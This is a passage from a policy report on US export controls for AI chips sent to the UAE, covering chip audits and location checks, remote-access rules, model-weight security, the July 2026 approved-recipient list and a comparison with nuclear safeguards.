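A second group of think-tank staff visited the UAE in December 2025, on a trip organized by the Middle East Institute and sponsored by the UAE embassy. One participant, a supporter of chip controls on China, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) of being "under no illusions" about the reason for the invitation. Both visits are useful evidence of what Emirati companies want Americans to see, but they differ from an inspection, in which the inspector chooses the building, the day and the rack.

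The US government can do some of the checking itself. Besides the Defense Department's contract auditors, it has a BIS export control officer in the UAE who can visit buyers. One officer could check a sample of chips but could hardly review months of login records from several large data centers. Chavez found no central US body that monitors how companies use exported AI technology. BIS's program for pre-approving foreign data centers would have brought audits and regular reports, but no Gulf company appeared to have joined it by October 2025.

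### Counting the chips

Suppose G42 has received all 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorized in November 2025, and BIS wants to know whether they are still in place. Checking every chip would be slow and disruptive, so an inspector would check a random sample.

If 1 percent of the chips (350) are missing, each chip chosen at random has a 99 percent chance of being present. The chance that 300 chosen chips are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An inspector who checks 300 chips therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

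A smaller theft takes much more work to find. If only 35 chips are missing, the inspector must check about 2,900 to have the same confidence.

How the inspector chooses the sample also matters, because GB300s usually come in racks of 72. A smuggler might take whole racks, and 350 chips fill about five of the roughly 486 at the site. An inspector who checks 300 serial numbers spread randomly over the whole site has a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. But an inspector who saves time by checking four complete racks, or 288 chips, has only about a 4 percent chance of choosing one of the missing racks.

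All this assumes that the list is accurate and the chips are real. Inspectors need serial numbers from the manufacturer and should read them electronically from working chips, because anyone can move a label from one chip to another. If the owner has several sites, inspectors should check them at about the same time, or the owner could move chips between them. A missing chip isn't proof of diversion, since some will be away for repair.

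### How smuggling has come to light elsewhere

Smugglers have tried to defeat this kind of check. In a New York case from March 2026, US prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of AI servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed many of them on to China. They also allege that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive auditors.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced another case, involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. The smugglers exported or tried to export them between October 2024 and May 2025, and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In both cases, the public evidence came from criminal investigators, who can search warehouses and read private messages, which data center auditors normally can't do.

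US officials also suspect Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The company drew wide attention in November 2026 because US authorities suspected one of its executives of spying for China, which Beijing denies. US officials have not yet given a public figure for missing chips.

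The United States has hidden location trackers in some shipments that it thought likely to end up in China. In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, Hussain (2026) proposes making trackers an open part of the US–UAE framework and basing future shipments on how well the UAE has complied. He also wants to use the UAE's export control system, which he describes as the only one in the Gulf for dual-use goods, to stop unauthorized transfers.

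Emirati customs officers are better placed than Americans to stop a crate at an airport. Relying on them would also save the United States money, but the checks would not be independent, because the UAE would be checking companies that its own leaders control. A tracker in a shipment gives separate evidence of where the equipment went, at least until the buyer finds and removes it.

### Location checks built into chips

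A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip combines the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. In ordinary optical fiber, where light is about a third slower, the limit is about 100 × *t* kilometers.

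If a server in Abu Dhabi sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers, because signals can't travel faster than light. A reply from the nearest part of China, about 2,400 kilometers away, would take at least 16 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer than it is. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy.

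The method depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip. Someone who copied the key could leave a small computer in Abu Dhabi to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A circle of 600 kilometers around Abu Dhabi also includes part of Iran, so confirming which country a chip is in would require faster replies and probably several servers. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

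In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the chip-tracking requirements in a proposed bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this".

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing, to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits. Core42 rents out AI computing and Humain plans to, so the requirement may well apply to both.

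### What Congress may require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent to any foreign country, including the UAE.

Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal, an on-site audit or one of a few other methods. One method would be enough. If Commerce chose audits, the chips would not need to report anything.

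The text refers to "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but the objection is sound, because a company that knows when auditors are coming can remove banned equipment or bring chips back from another site. The IAEA uses short-notice inspections for the same reason.

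On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement". Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China.

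### Checking customers

A data center operator first checks a customer's name. Chavez reports that G42 and its affiliates have promised to check business partners against the US Consolidated Screening List, which combines several government lists of restricted companies and people. This identifies a listed company that uses its own name, but not a new firm that a Chinese developer has set up in Dubai to rent chips.

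To find the front company, G42 would have to ask who owns it, where its money comes from and why it needs so much computing power, then compare the answers with what the company does. If a customer that claims to run a property website rents thousands of chips for three months, G42 should at least call to ask why.

Frontier training is the easiest use to spot. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost 13,000 H100s three months at full speed, and two or three times as many chips in practice. A customer could split the order among ten front companies, but the chips would still need to exchange data constantly, so the operator would see heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated accounts.

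Smaller jobs are harder to judge, because adapting an existing model or running a finished one can take few chips and look like ordinary business. G42's closer checks on customers who train frontier models are sensible, but they leave much of the remote-access problem unsolved.

### Why a chip count cannot detect remote access

Using a chip remotely doesn't change its serial number or delay its location signal, so an inspector could check all 35,000 chips without learning who had used them.

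The evidence of whether the conditions are kept is in usage records, which show the account, where the user logged in from, the number of chips used and the hours. Microsoft holds these records for the systems it runs, but G42 and Humain hold them for theirs.

Even an accurate record shows only which account was used, not who used it. A Chinese engineer could borrow the account of a colleague in Dubai, connect through a computer in a permitted country or buy computing time from one of G42's customers. The operator can make this harder by banning resale, requiring physical security keys and investigating unusual logins. A customer willing to lie and with a cooperative partner in the UAE could still get past these measures.

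Encryption that protects Emirati data could also prevent a US inspector from seeing what a customer had run, leaving only outward signs such as hours of use and the amount of data sent. Core42's software on Microsoft's cloud encrypts the data so that a foreign government with legal power over the cloud provider might obtain it but could not read it. CSIS names the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad, as one such power. The UAE has good reasons to want this protection, especially for health records. G42's health company had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by the time of the 2024 visit.

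After the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, G42 said it intended to provide continuous, verifiable information about where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized. It also intends to track computing use cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

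The plan could help considerably if the records went straight to US officials and G42 could not alter them. But G42 says only that it intends to include these features, and if someone opened an account through a front company, even a tamper-proof record would show the front company's name rather than the real user's.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they feared tighter US rules. Many such rentals broke no US law until that month, when BIS began requiring licenses for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Even before then, a rental could violate the conditions of a particular license, so the Gulf operators had to detect customers that a competitor might have been able to serve legally.

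### Protecting model weights from a state

A thief has to copy model weights only once, and nothing appears to be missing because the owner still has the original. The files are small by data-center standards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send off-site in under 14 minutes.

CSIS cites a RAND analysis that found protecting model weights takes much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers now have. In 2024, RAND described five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hackers. Level 5 is meant to withstand even those states' top-priority operations.

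To approach Level 5, a company would have to keep the weights on isolated networks, give very few people access to them and use hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights. It would also have to physically limit how much data can leave the site. The researchers did not think a company could achieve this level at the time, and expected that it would need help from national security agencies to do so.

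Limiting outgoing data protects busy commercial sites less than sites that need to send out little data. If only 1 megabit a second can leave, copying the one-terabyte model takes about 93 days. But a service that produces a million tokens (fragments of words) a second has to send out about 32 megabits a second, and a thief who could use that whole connection would need only about three days. A busy commercial site would therefore also need people or software watching for unusual traffic.

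Another problem at the Gulf sites is that the local partner controls the building. Microsoft-operated sites there reportedly use "military-grade" encryption, which protects model weights in storage or in transit, but the processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Some newer processors keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, which should protect a model from the building's owners.

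That protection has weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that were supposed to protect data in this way. They also showed how those keys could undermine Nvidia's version of the protection. An Emirati data-center employee who has a few hours alone with the hardware might therefore be a greater danger to a model than a hacker working remotely from Beijing.

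Microsoft has considered what Chavez calls a "vault-within-a-vault", a separate area inside the data center with its own physical and digital barriers around the advanced chips and model weights. This would help keep out G42's ordinary staff, but it would be less effective if the Emirati state wanted to get in.

G42's published controls fall far short of Level 5. CSIS notes that standard data-center security mostly addresses privacy and cybercrime, not a full attack by a country such as China. Many American sites have the same weakness, so moving a model from Abu Dhabi to Virginia would address concerns about who owns the building but would still leave the model exposed to Chinese hackers. For now, a developer that considers the theft of a model by a state unacceptable should keep its weights out of any site with this level of security, in either country.

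### Banned equipment and staff

Equipment is easier to check than customers because an inspector can look at it, compare purchase records with what is in the racks, and scan the network for unlisted devices. Microsoft's staff watched G42 remove Huawei hardware, but someone has to keep checking that it hasn't come back. The checks also have to cover the data center's network switches, cameras and power controls, as well as its servers.

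Conditions are harder to check when customers share a building. CSIS notes that Microsoft, Dell and Huawei had reportedly signed up as customers of one large solar-powered data center in Dubai. If a license banned Chinese equipment from the entire building, a site like that could not qualify. If the ban covered only the rooms with American chips, inspectors would have to trace every network connection between those rooms and the rest of the building.

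Staff checks begin with passports, work histories and US sanctions lists, and companies can apply these fairly easily to their own employees. The checks are weaker for subcontractors' technicians and for engineers who administer the computers from another country. A remote engineer may have more control over the chips than anyone in the building but never appear in its entry records. Inspectors should therefore check who has administrator accounts as well as who has door passes.

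### When a site outgrows its approval

Chavez's data center starts with 100,000 licensed chips but could far exceed its approved size within a few years. If the operator adds 5,000 chips every three months, each addition is at most 5 percent of the site's existing size, but after three years the site has 160,000 chips.

Electricity use offers an independent check. At Humain's planned density of just over 300 chips per megawatt, the site's demand would rise from about 310 to 500 megawatts. Officials could compare power bills with the chip inventory and look for new substations and cooling equipment in satellite images. They would also need to know the chip models, because replacing old chips with faster ones can add computing power without much new construction.

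A simple remedy would be to set a limit on the computing power of the whole campus and require a new review before the operator exceeds it. Chavez found that neither of the Trump administration's two main 2025 policy documents on AI exports explicitly addresses this kind of growth. BIS could still write such a limit into individual licenses if the operator needs a license for its next chips.

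## Lifting the conditions: the approved list of July 2026

Since July 10, 2026, most companies planning large AI data centers in the UAE have not needed a license for their next chips. On that day, BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes longstanding US allies in Europe and Asia. The UAE is the first Arab country in A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

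### What BIS changed and what it kept

A:5 status by itself would have ended the chip license requirement for the whole country. BIS avoided that result by writing the UAE into the requirement by name. As the Federal Register text sets out, an exporter can skip the license only if the final recipient and every end user are on a new approved list:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces
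- G42, with its cloud subsidiary, and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The agencies and the American companies also gained full use of the Strategic Trade Authorization, which exempts many military goods, satellites and sensitive civilian items from licensing. For instance, an American company can use it to import thermal cameras to guard a data center. G42 and Core42 are on the list for chips only.

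BIS set no limit on how many chips a listed recipient may import or how large a model it may train. The list also does not require recipients to report usage, accept audits or turn away Chinese customers. BIS classed the rule as "not significant" and expected exporters to file about 50 fewer license applications a year, saving them $950 in paperwork. The 2025 agreement reportedly provided for up to 500,000 chips a year.

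Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can object to an ordinary license, have no stated role. BIS promised to consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record for the Strategic Trade Authorization, but it published no equivalent test for chips.

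### Five shipments

Suppose an exporter sends one rack of Nvidia GB300s to each of five buyers in the UAE in December 2026.

| Recipient | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defense | No | All government agencies are on the list |
| G42 | No, until April 6, 2027 | On the list by name, for chips only |
| Microsoft's UAE subsidiary | No | The parent company is on the list, with no expiry date |
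| e& | Yes | Not on the list, which excludes state-owned corporations unless BIS names them |
| MGX | Yes | Not on the list, though BIS intends to favor its applications |

BIS excluded government contractors from the exemption that covers the ministry, so the exporter would probably need a license if the ministry wanted a state-owned arms maker to use the rack on its behalf.

G42's exemption has limits too. The American entries cover all subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only the holding company and one cloud company. If the rack is for G42's health company to own and use, the exporter apparently needs a license. G42 would also need one to transfer the rack to that company later, because the requirement covers transfers within the UAE.

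Microsoft is in the best position because it can install the rack in a G42 building and run it there as before, and its status has no end date.

The state-owned telecommunications company e&, which has worked with Huawei, can apply for a license or ask to join the list. It could also rent time on Core42's chips. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so an unlisted company may be able to use chips it could not import.

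MGX needs a license, but BIS "intends to favorably review" its applications. BIS can attach security conditions to a license, so MGX, an investment company that G42 helped to found, may get its chips on stricter terms than G42 does.

Exporters still have to make other checks when an end user is on the list. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) tells exporters to confirm that BIS has approved every end user for the particular authorization the exporter is using, and to continue their usual reviews of sanctions, restricted parties and intended uses.

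### What it means to become a US company

G42's and Core42's places on the list expire automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says in its explanation of the rule that if the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status.

BIS doesn't define the phrase. G42 could incorporate in Delaware, move its headquarters to the United States or sell most of its shares to Americans, with different effects. Incorporation would make it easier for American courts to reach the company and for BIS to penalize it. A sale might change much less. If passive American funds bought 51 percent of the shares, Sheikh Tahnoun could still choose the managers, and the funds would have little reason to examine login records in Abu Dhabi.

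Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security, whose analysts think this would give the US government more oversight. The reported talks have been more modest so far. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

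In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). Neither report describes a completed sale, and a company still in exploratory talks in September would have to move fast to sell a majority stake by April.

BIS can extend G42's status past the deadline by issuing a notice. G42 can also apply in the ordinary way, and an application filed by early March should receive an answer before the status expires.

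If G42 doubts that BIS will renew its status, a temporary exemption also gives it a reason to import as many chips as it can before April. The 2025 agreement reportedly reserved 100,000 chips a year for the company. At that rate, it could import about 74,000 in 270 days, more than twice the 35,000 that its 2025 license covered. G42 would then already have those chips when US officials decided whether it should get more.

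### Approving names instead of data centers

BIS already had another way to spare trusted buyers from applying for every shipment. Its Data Center Validated End User program, opened in September 2024, offered advance approval to foreign data centers that accepted duties on security, audits and reporting. The Diffusion Rule would have added baseline security obligations from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS never enforced it.

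Under that program, BIS would have approved a data center based on how its operator ran it, whereas under the July rule it approves the company. The list has a column for addresses, but BIS left it blank for G42 and Core42, and nothing else in their entries ties the chips to a particular site. G42 can therefore put license-free chips in any of its Emirati buildings, including ones that no American official has seen.

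Reporting duties would also have let BIS easily prove a violation by showing that a report was missing. Without those duties, officials have to discover the misuse itself.

No one in the Gulf is known to have joined the stricter program, so it protected nothing there. Companies could seek individual licenses instead, and their governments could negotiate over those licenses with Washington. The July rule removed most of the remaining reason to apply to the program, because a company that gets its chips without audits is unlikely to volunteer for them, except to win customers who care about audits.

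### What the United States got in return

Just Security's analysts argue that the Trump administration gave up control over computing power and asked for very little. They write that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments, and that Chinese companies may find it easier to use chips in the UAE remotely. They also expect US officials to have less legal authority and less visibility in protecting model weights. They found no new Emirati security commitment and no visible concession on China or Russia.

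Export law supports their view of the conditions, because a license's terms stop applying once the license is no longer needed. The terms attached to G42's first chips, whatever they were, therefore appear to have lapsed in July, along with the terms of Microsoft's license. Microsoft's contract with G42 is still in force, but it appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs.

BIS gave the US alliance with the UAE as its main reason for the change. In the Federal Register, it cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its proxies, and wrote that the UAE "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign of strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS also pointed to more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

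On security, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and noted that an American export control officer works there with the Emirati authorities. This is a fair argument about diversion, since customs controls can stop a shipment of chips, but it has less to do with remote access. BIS did not cite any inspection of G42's data centers, and the Emirati ambassador had confirmed the first delivery of chips only in May. The war and the alliance explain the timing better than a two-month compliance record does.

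Core42 has called commentary of this kind inaccurate. Some lawyers also think the press exaggerated the change. In the National Law Review, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out that the rule widens access to exemptions without abolishing licensing, and that BIS must approve recipients by name. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) similarly contrasts the headlines with the practical benefit for some Emirati companies.

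The lawyers are right about a company like e&, which still needs permission, but their point doesn't help much with G42, which already has it.

A better argument for the rule is that Part 744 of the export regulations still applies. It restricts exports based on the buyer and the intended use, including exports to companies on the Entity List and exports for weapons of mass destruction. BIS states that a place on the approved list "does not overcome" these restrictions. But BIS did loosen some of them for the UAE. When the country left group D:4, exporters no longer faced certain restrictions on supplying goods there for missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers.

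The rule also gives the UAE a benefit unrelated to chips by reducing some mandatory filings with the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

Sheikh Tahnoun's reported stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, makes the exchange harder to judge. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars and notes that the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, also helped found the company. Its analysts suggest the connection "may also have helped" the UAE get its new status.

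Their evidence is circumstantial, and BIS's published reasons for the rule do not address the investment.

Just Security's analysts think new leadership in Washington might reverse the decision. Even if the suspicion is wrong, a rule that many in Congress regard as a favor is easier to attack than one based on a published inspection.

### Chinese customers and the November rule

The July rule left a gap in the controls on remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A license could still bar a data center from serving Chinese customers, but the listed Emirati recipients no longer needed licenses.

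BIS closed part of this gap on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

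If a data center begins serving such customers after delivery, its owner or operator also needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centers already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on BIS's performance scale, which is around 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000) or fewer than 375 of the faster GB300s. BIS counts the chips in linked data centers together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them.

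A Chinese developer that kept to 750 H100s would need about 21 years at full speed to match the largest known training run. It could still adapt an existing model or run a finished one for many customers.

The rule seems to apply to the recipients on the approved list. BIS placed the new control in Part 744, which the July rule left in force for everyone on the list, and the control covers data centers "wherever located". BIS's summary mentions no exemption for the UAE. The exemption it describes for American companies belongs to a separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

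This is an inference from how the two rules fit together, and BIS has not announced a case that tests it. If it is correct, G42, Core42 and Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary all need a license for chips that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

Critics of the July rule were therefore right about remote access for four months, and they are still partly right because the November rule is looser than the terms that lapsed. Microsoft's old license banned training models for people from embargoed countries at any scale and kept staff from those countries out of the facility. The new rule applies only at 750 H100s or more, and it covers customers but not employees.

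BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for this purpose and then quietly start training a language model on them. That training would require a license, but the data-center operator would first have to notice the change.

The safeguards depend on what the operator knows about its customers. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether Chinese companies indirectly own them, but a front company with a nominal Emirati owner could still pass those checks.

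The rule has little effect on what listed companies do for themselves. G42, for example, doesn't need a license to train a model of any size on its own chips. BIS also used the rule to formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on exporting model weights.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule, according to a BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The council is part of the White House, so its role suggests that people inside the administration, and not only its critics, were concerned about rented chips.

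### What Washington can do after a breach

Suppose that in March 2027 American intelligence learns that Core42 has rented 2,000 H100s to a front company for a Chinese developer. That is 32 million points of computing power, well above the threshold. If Core42 knew who the customer was, or had good reason to know, it needed a license and broke US export rules by renting the chips without one.

The easiest response would be for BIS to let Core42's temporary status end on April 6 without renewing it. If BIS has already made the status permanent, it would have to remove Core42 from the list. It could do so quickly, since it created the list without asking for public comment. But BIS has published no standard for removal, so a company can't know in advance which violations would lead to it.

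Once off the list, Core42 would need a license for new chips, which BIS could refuse. The license requirement also covers some related software and technology, so the company might lose part of its technical support. Removal would hurt while most of Stargate UAE's planned computing power was still to be installed, but less once the chips had arrived. The Chinese developer would keep any model it had already trained.

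BIS had finer control when it approved chips in installments. After a minor violation, it could delay the next 10,000 chips or add a reporting requirement to the next license. Now a company is either on the approved list or off it, and officials may hesitate to remove a partner over a late report or one suspicious customer.

For a serious breach, BIS could put Core42 on the Entity List and penalize any American exporter that knowingly took part. Under the November rule, Commerce is also to consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status under the export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE could therefore lose its place in A:5 because of one company's actions, which gives the Emirati government a reason to supervise companies that have signed nothing with Washington.

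Such penalties would also harm the United States. Blacklisting G42 could interrupt OpenAI's and Microsoft's work in G42's buildings before it stopped an Emirati project. It would also antagonize a government that BIS has just praised for its help against Iran. The threat is believable as a response to a large transfer of chips to China, but not to a much less serious violation.

If G42 does sell a majority of its shares to Americans, the new owners would provide another channel for oversight. Congress could summon them, regulators could demand records from them, and they could replace managers who hid a violation. They would also lose money if BIS cut off the company's chips, which should make them want to prevent violations but would also make them well-connected opponents of any penalty. A contract giving the new owners or US officials access to usage records would help oversight more than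 American ownership alone.

### What Congress and Saudi Arabia want

Members of Congress want controls on remote access that don't depend on BIS. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The November rule partly closes the same gap, but it would be easier to undo than a law. A later administration could withdraw it, as the Trump administration did with the Diffusion Rule.

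The Chip Security Act would affect the UAE more directly, because its security checks would also apply to G42's license-free chips. That would restore some of the physical checking that may have ended in July. Neither bill is aimed at the approved list.

Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's chip policy. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). From then, about three months before G42's status expires, they will be able to call hearings on the company. BIS may find it harder to extend that status without explaining what G42 has done to deserve it.

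Saudi Arabia has an obvious reason to want a similar list, because Humain still needs licenses. In July, Just Security's analysts predicted that Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states would seek the same treatment as the UAE, though they did not report any negotiations. They also doubted that the United States could keep favoring one partner over the others. If Saudi officials ask, they can point out that the UAE got its new status without making any new public security commitment.

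## Whether the Gulf conditions work like full-scope safeguards

The Gulf conditions resemble the item-specific safeguards of the 1970s more than the full-scope safeguards that nuclear suppliers later required. They apply to American chips and the companies that receive them, but not to the rest of a Gulf country's AI work. They are weaker than item-specific safeguards in one respect, because a Gulf company can apparently use its American chips to train any model it likes, while a state that imports an inspected reactor may not use it to make a bomb.

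| Feature | Full-scope safeguards | Gulf licenses and the Microsoft contract, 2024–25 | UAE since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All current and future nuclear activities in the state | Licensed chips, and the systems Microsoft runs in G42's buildings | Mainly large-scale use by Chinese companies; the Microsoft contract continues |
| Inspector | IAEA | Microsoft, its joint committee with G42, and BIS | Microsoft on its own systems; BIS elsewhere, though recipients have no published duty to accept audits |
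| Unity of suppliers | 27 states in 1992, under common guidelines | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Duration | As long as the state's agreement with the IAEA is in force | As long as the chips need a license; the contract's term is secret | Until BIS changes the rule; G42's status ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS renews it |
| Penalty | The IAEA can report the state to the UN Security Council; suppliers can stop selling | Financial penalties; loss of the license | Removal from the approved list; the Entity List |

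Saudi Arabia still buys under individual licenses, without a contract like Microsoft's.

### One company or the whole country

Conditions that cover only some of a country's chips have the same flaw as inspections that cover only some of its reactors. Suppose an Emirati company uses 20,000 H100s that no condition covers to serve banks and hospitals. It then imports 20,000 more under strict conditions and moves the banks and hospitals onto the new chips. An inspector of the new chips sees only ordinary customers. The old chips are now available for training, and at full speed they could match the compute of the largest known training run in under ten months.

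The choice of inspector affects who will believe the results. A private finding by BIS that Core42 is complying may satisfy an American exporter, but it would not satisfy other members of an agreement on frontier AI, who would want to know whether a rival was training a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi.

Chip suppliers should find it easier to unite than nuclear suppliers did. O'Keefe (2024) writes in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

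So far these countries have not agreed on terms of sale. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners, including the UAE, Qatar and Israel, signed the San Francisco Declaration under the Pax Silica initiative. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes a "common understanding" of which technologies need protection and a proposal for five working groups. Those groups could eventually draft a common condition for buyers, in which case the UAE, one of the largest buyers, would help write it.

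Full-scope safeguards are not permanent either, since a state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. But the state has to leave openly, and its duties continue until it does. BIS ended the license terms on the UAE's chips by amending its own rule, so the UAE did not have to renounce anything. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) calls the new arrangement "strictly administrative", so the United States could restore the old terms just as quickly.

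The Gulf conditions compare well with full-scope safeguards only on penalties. The IAEA can only refer a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action, while BIS can cut off a company by itself. However, BIS has no published rule that would make a recipient's own frontier training a violation.

### What the recipient may train for itself

Full-scope safeguards restrain the buyer, whereas the Gulf conditions mostly restrain China by requiring the buyer to keep Chinese companies out. A policy on havens must also restrain the buyer, and only a few terms and promises in or around the deals come close to doing so.

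The assurance agreement requires Microsoft and G42 to meet or exceed US standards on "responsible AI". No federal law limits the size or abilities of the models an American developer may train, so G42 can meet the standard without giving up any particular model.

G42 more closely checks customers who train frontier models, but nothing published suggests that anyone performs the same checks on G42's own researchers. A stricter licensing system might not have filled this gap. Chavez notes that even BIS's program for pre-approving data centers would not necessarily let US officials see how a partner trains its models.

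G42 has promised more than the published deals require. In May 2024 it was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls them voluntary. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

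G42 published its thresholds in February 2025, in a framework it wrote with help from SaferAI and METR, two organizations that study AI risk. G42 watches for two dangerous abilities, helping to develop biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. It lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", although an agreement on frontier AI would probably have to cover autonomy. G42 assigns each model one of four levels of protection against misuse and one of four levels of security against theft.

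If G42 found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the framework would call for stronger protections, and the Seoul commitment would require G42 to stop if those were not enough. But G42 would be judging its own model. Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) reports that the governance board consists of company executives and that annual external reviews are planned. An outside reviewer can criticize a training run but has no stated power to halt it, and G42 can rewrite its thresholds.

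G42 still did better than many companies by publishing a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one, out of twenty that had promised to. The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi research body that built the Falcon model, made that promise at the Seoul summit but is not among the twelve. Neither is Humain, which launched a year after the summit.

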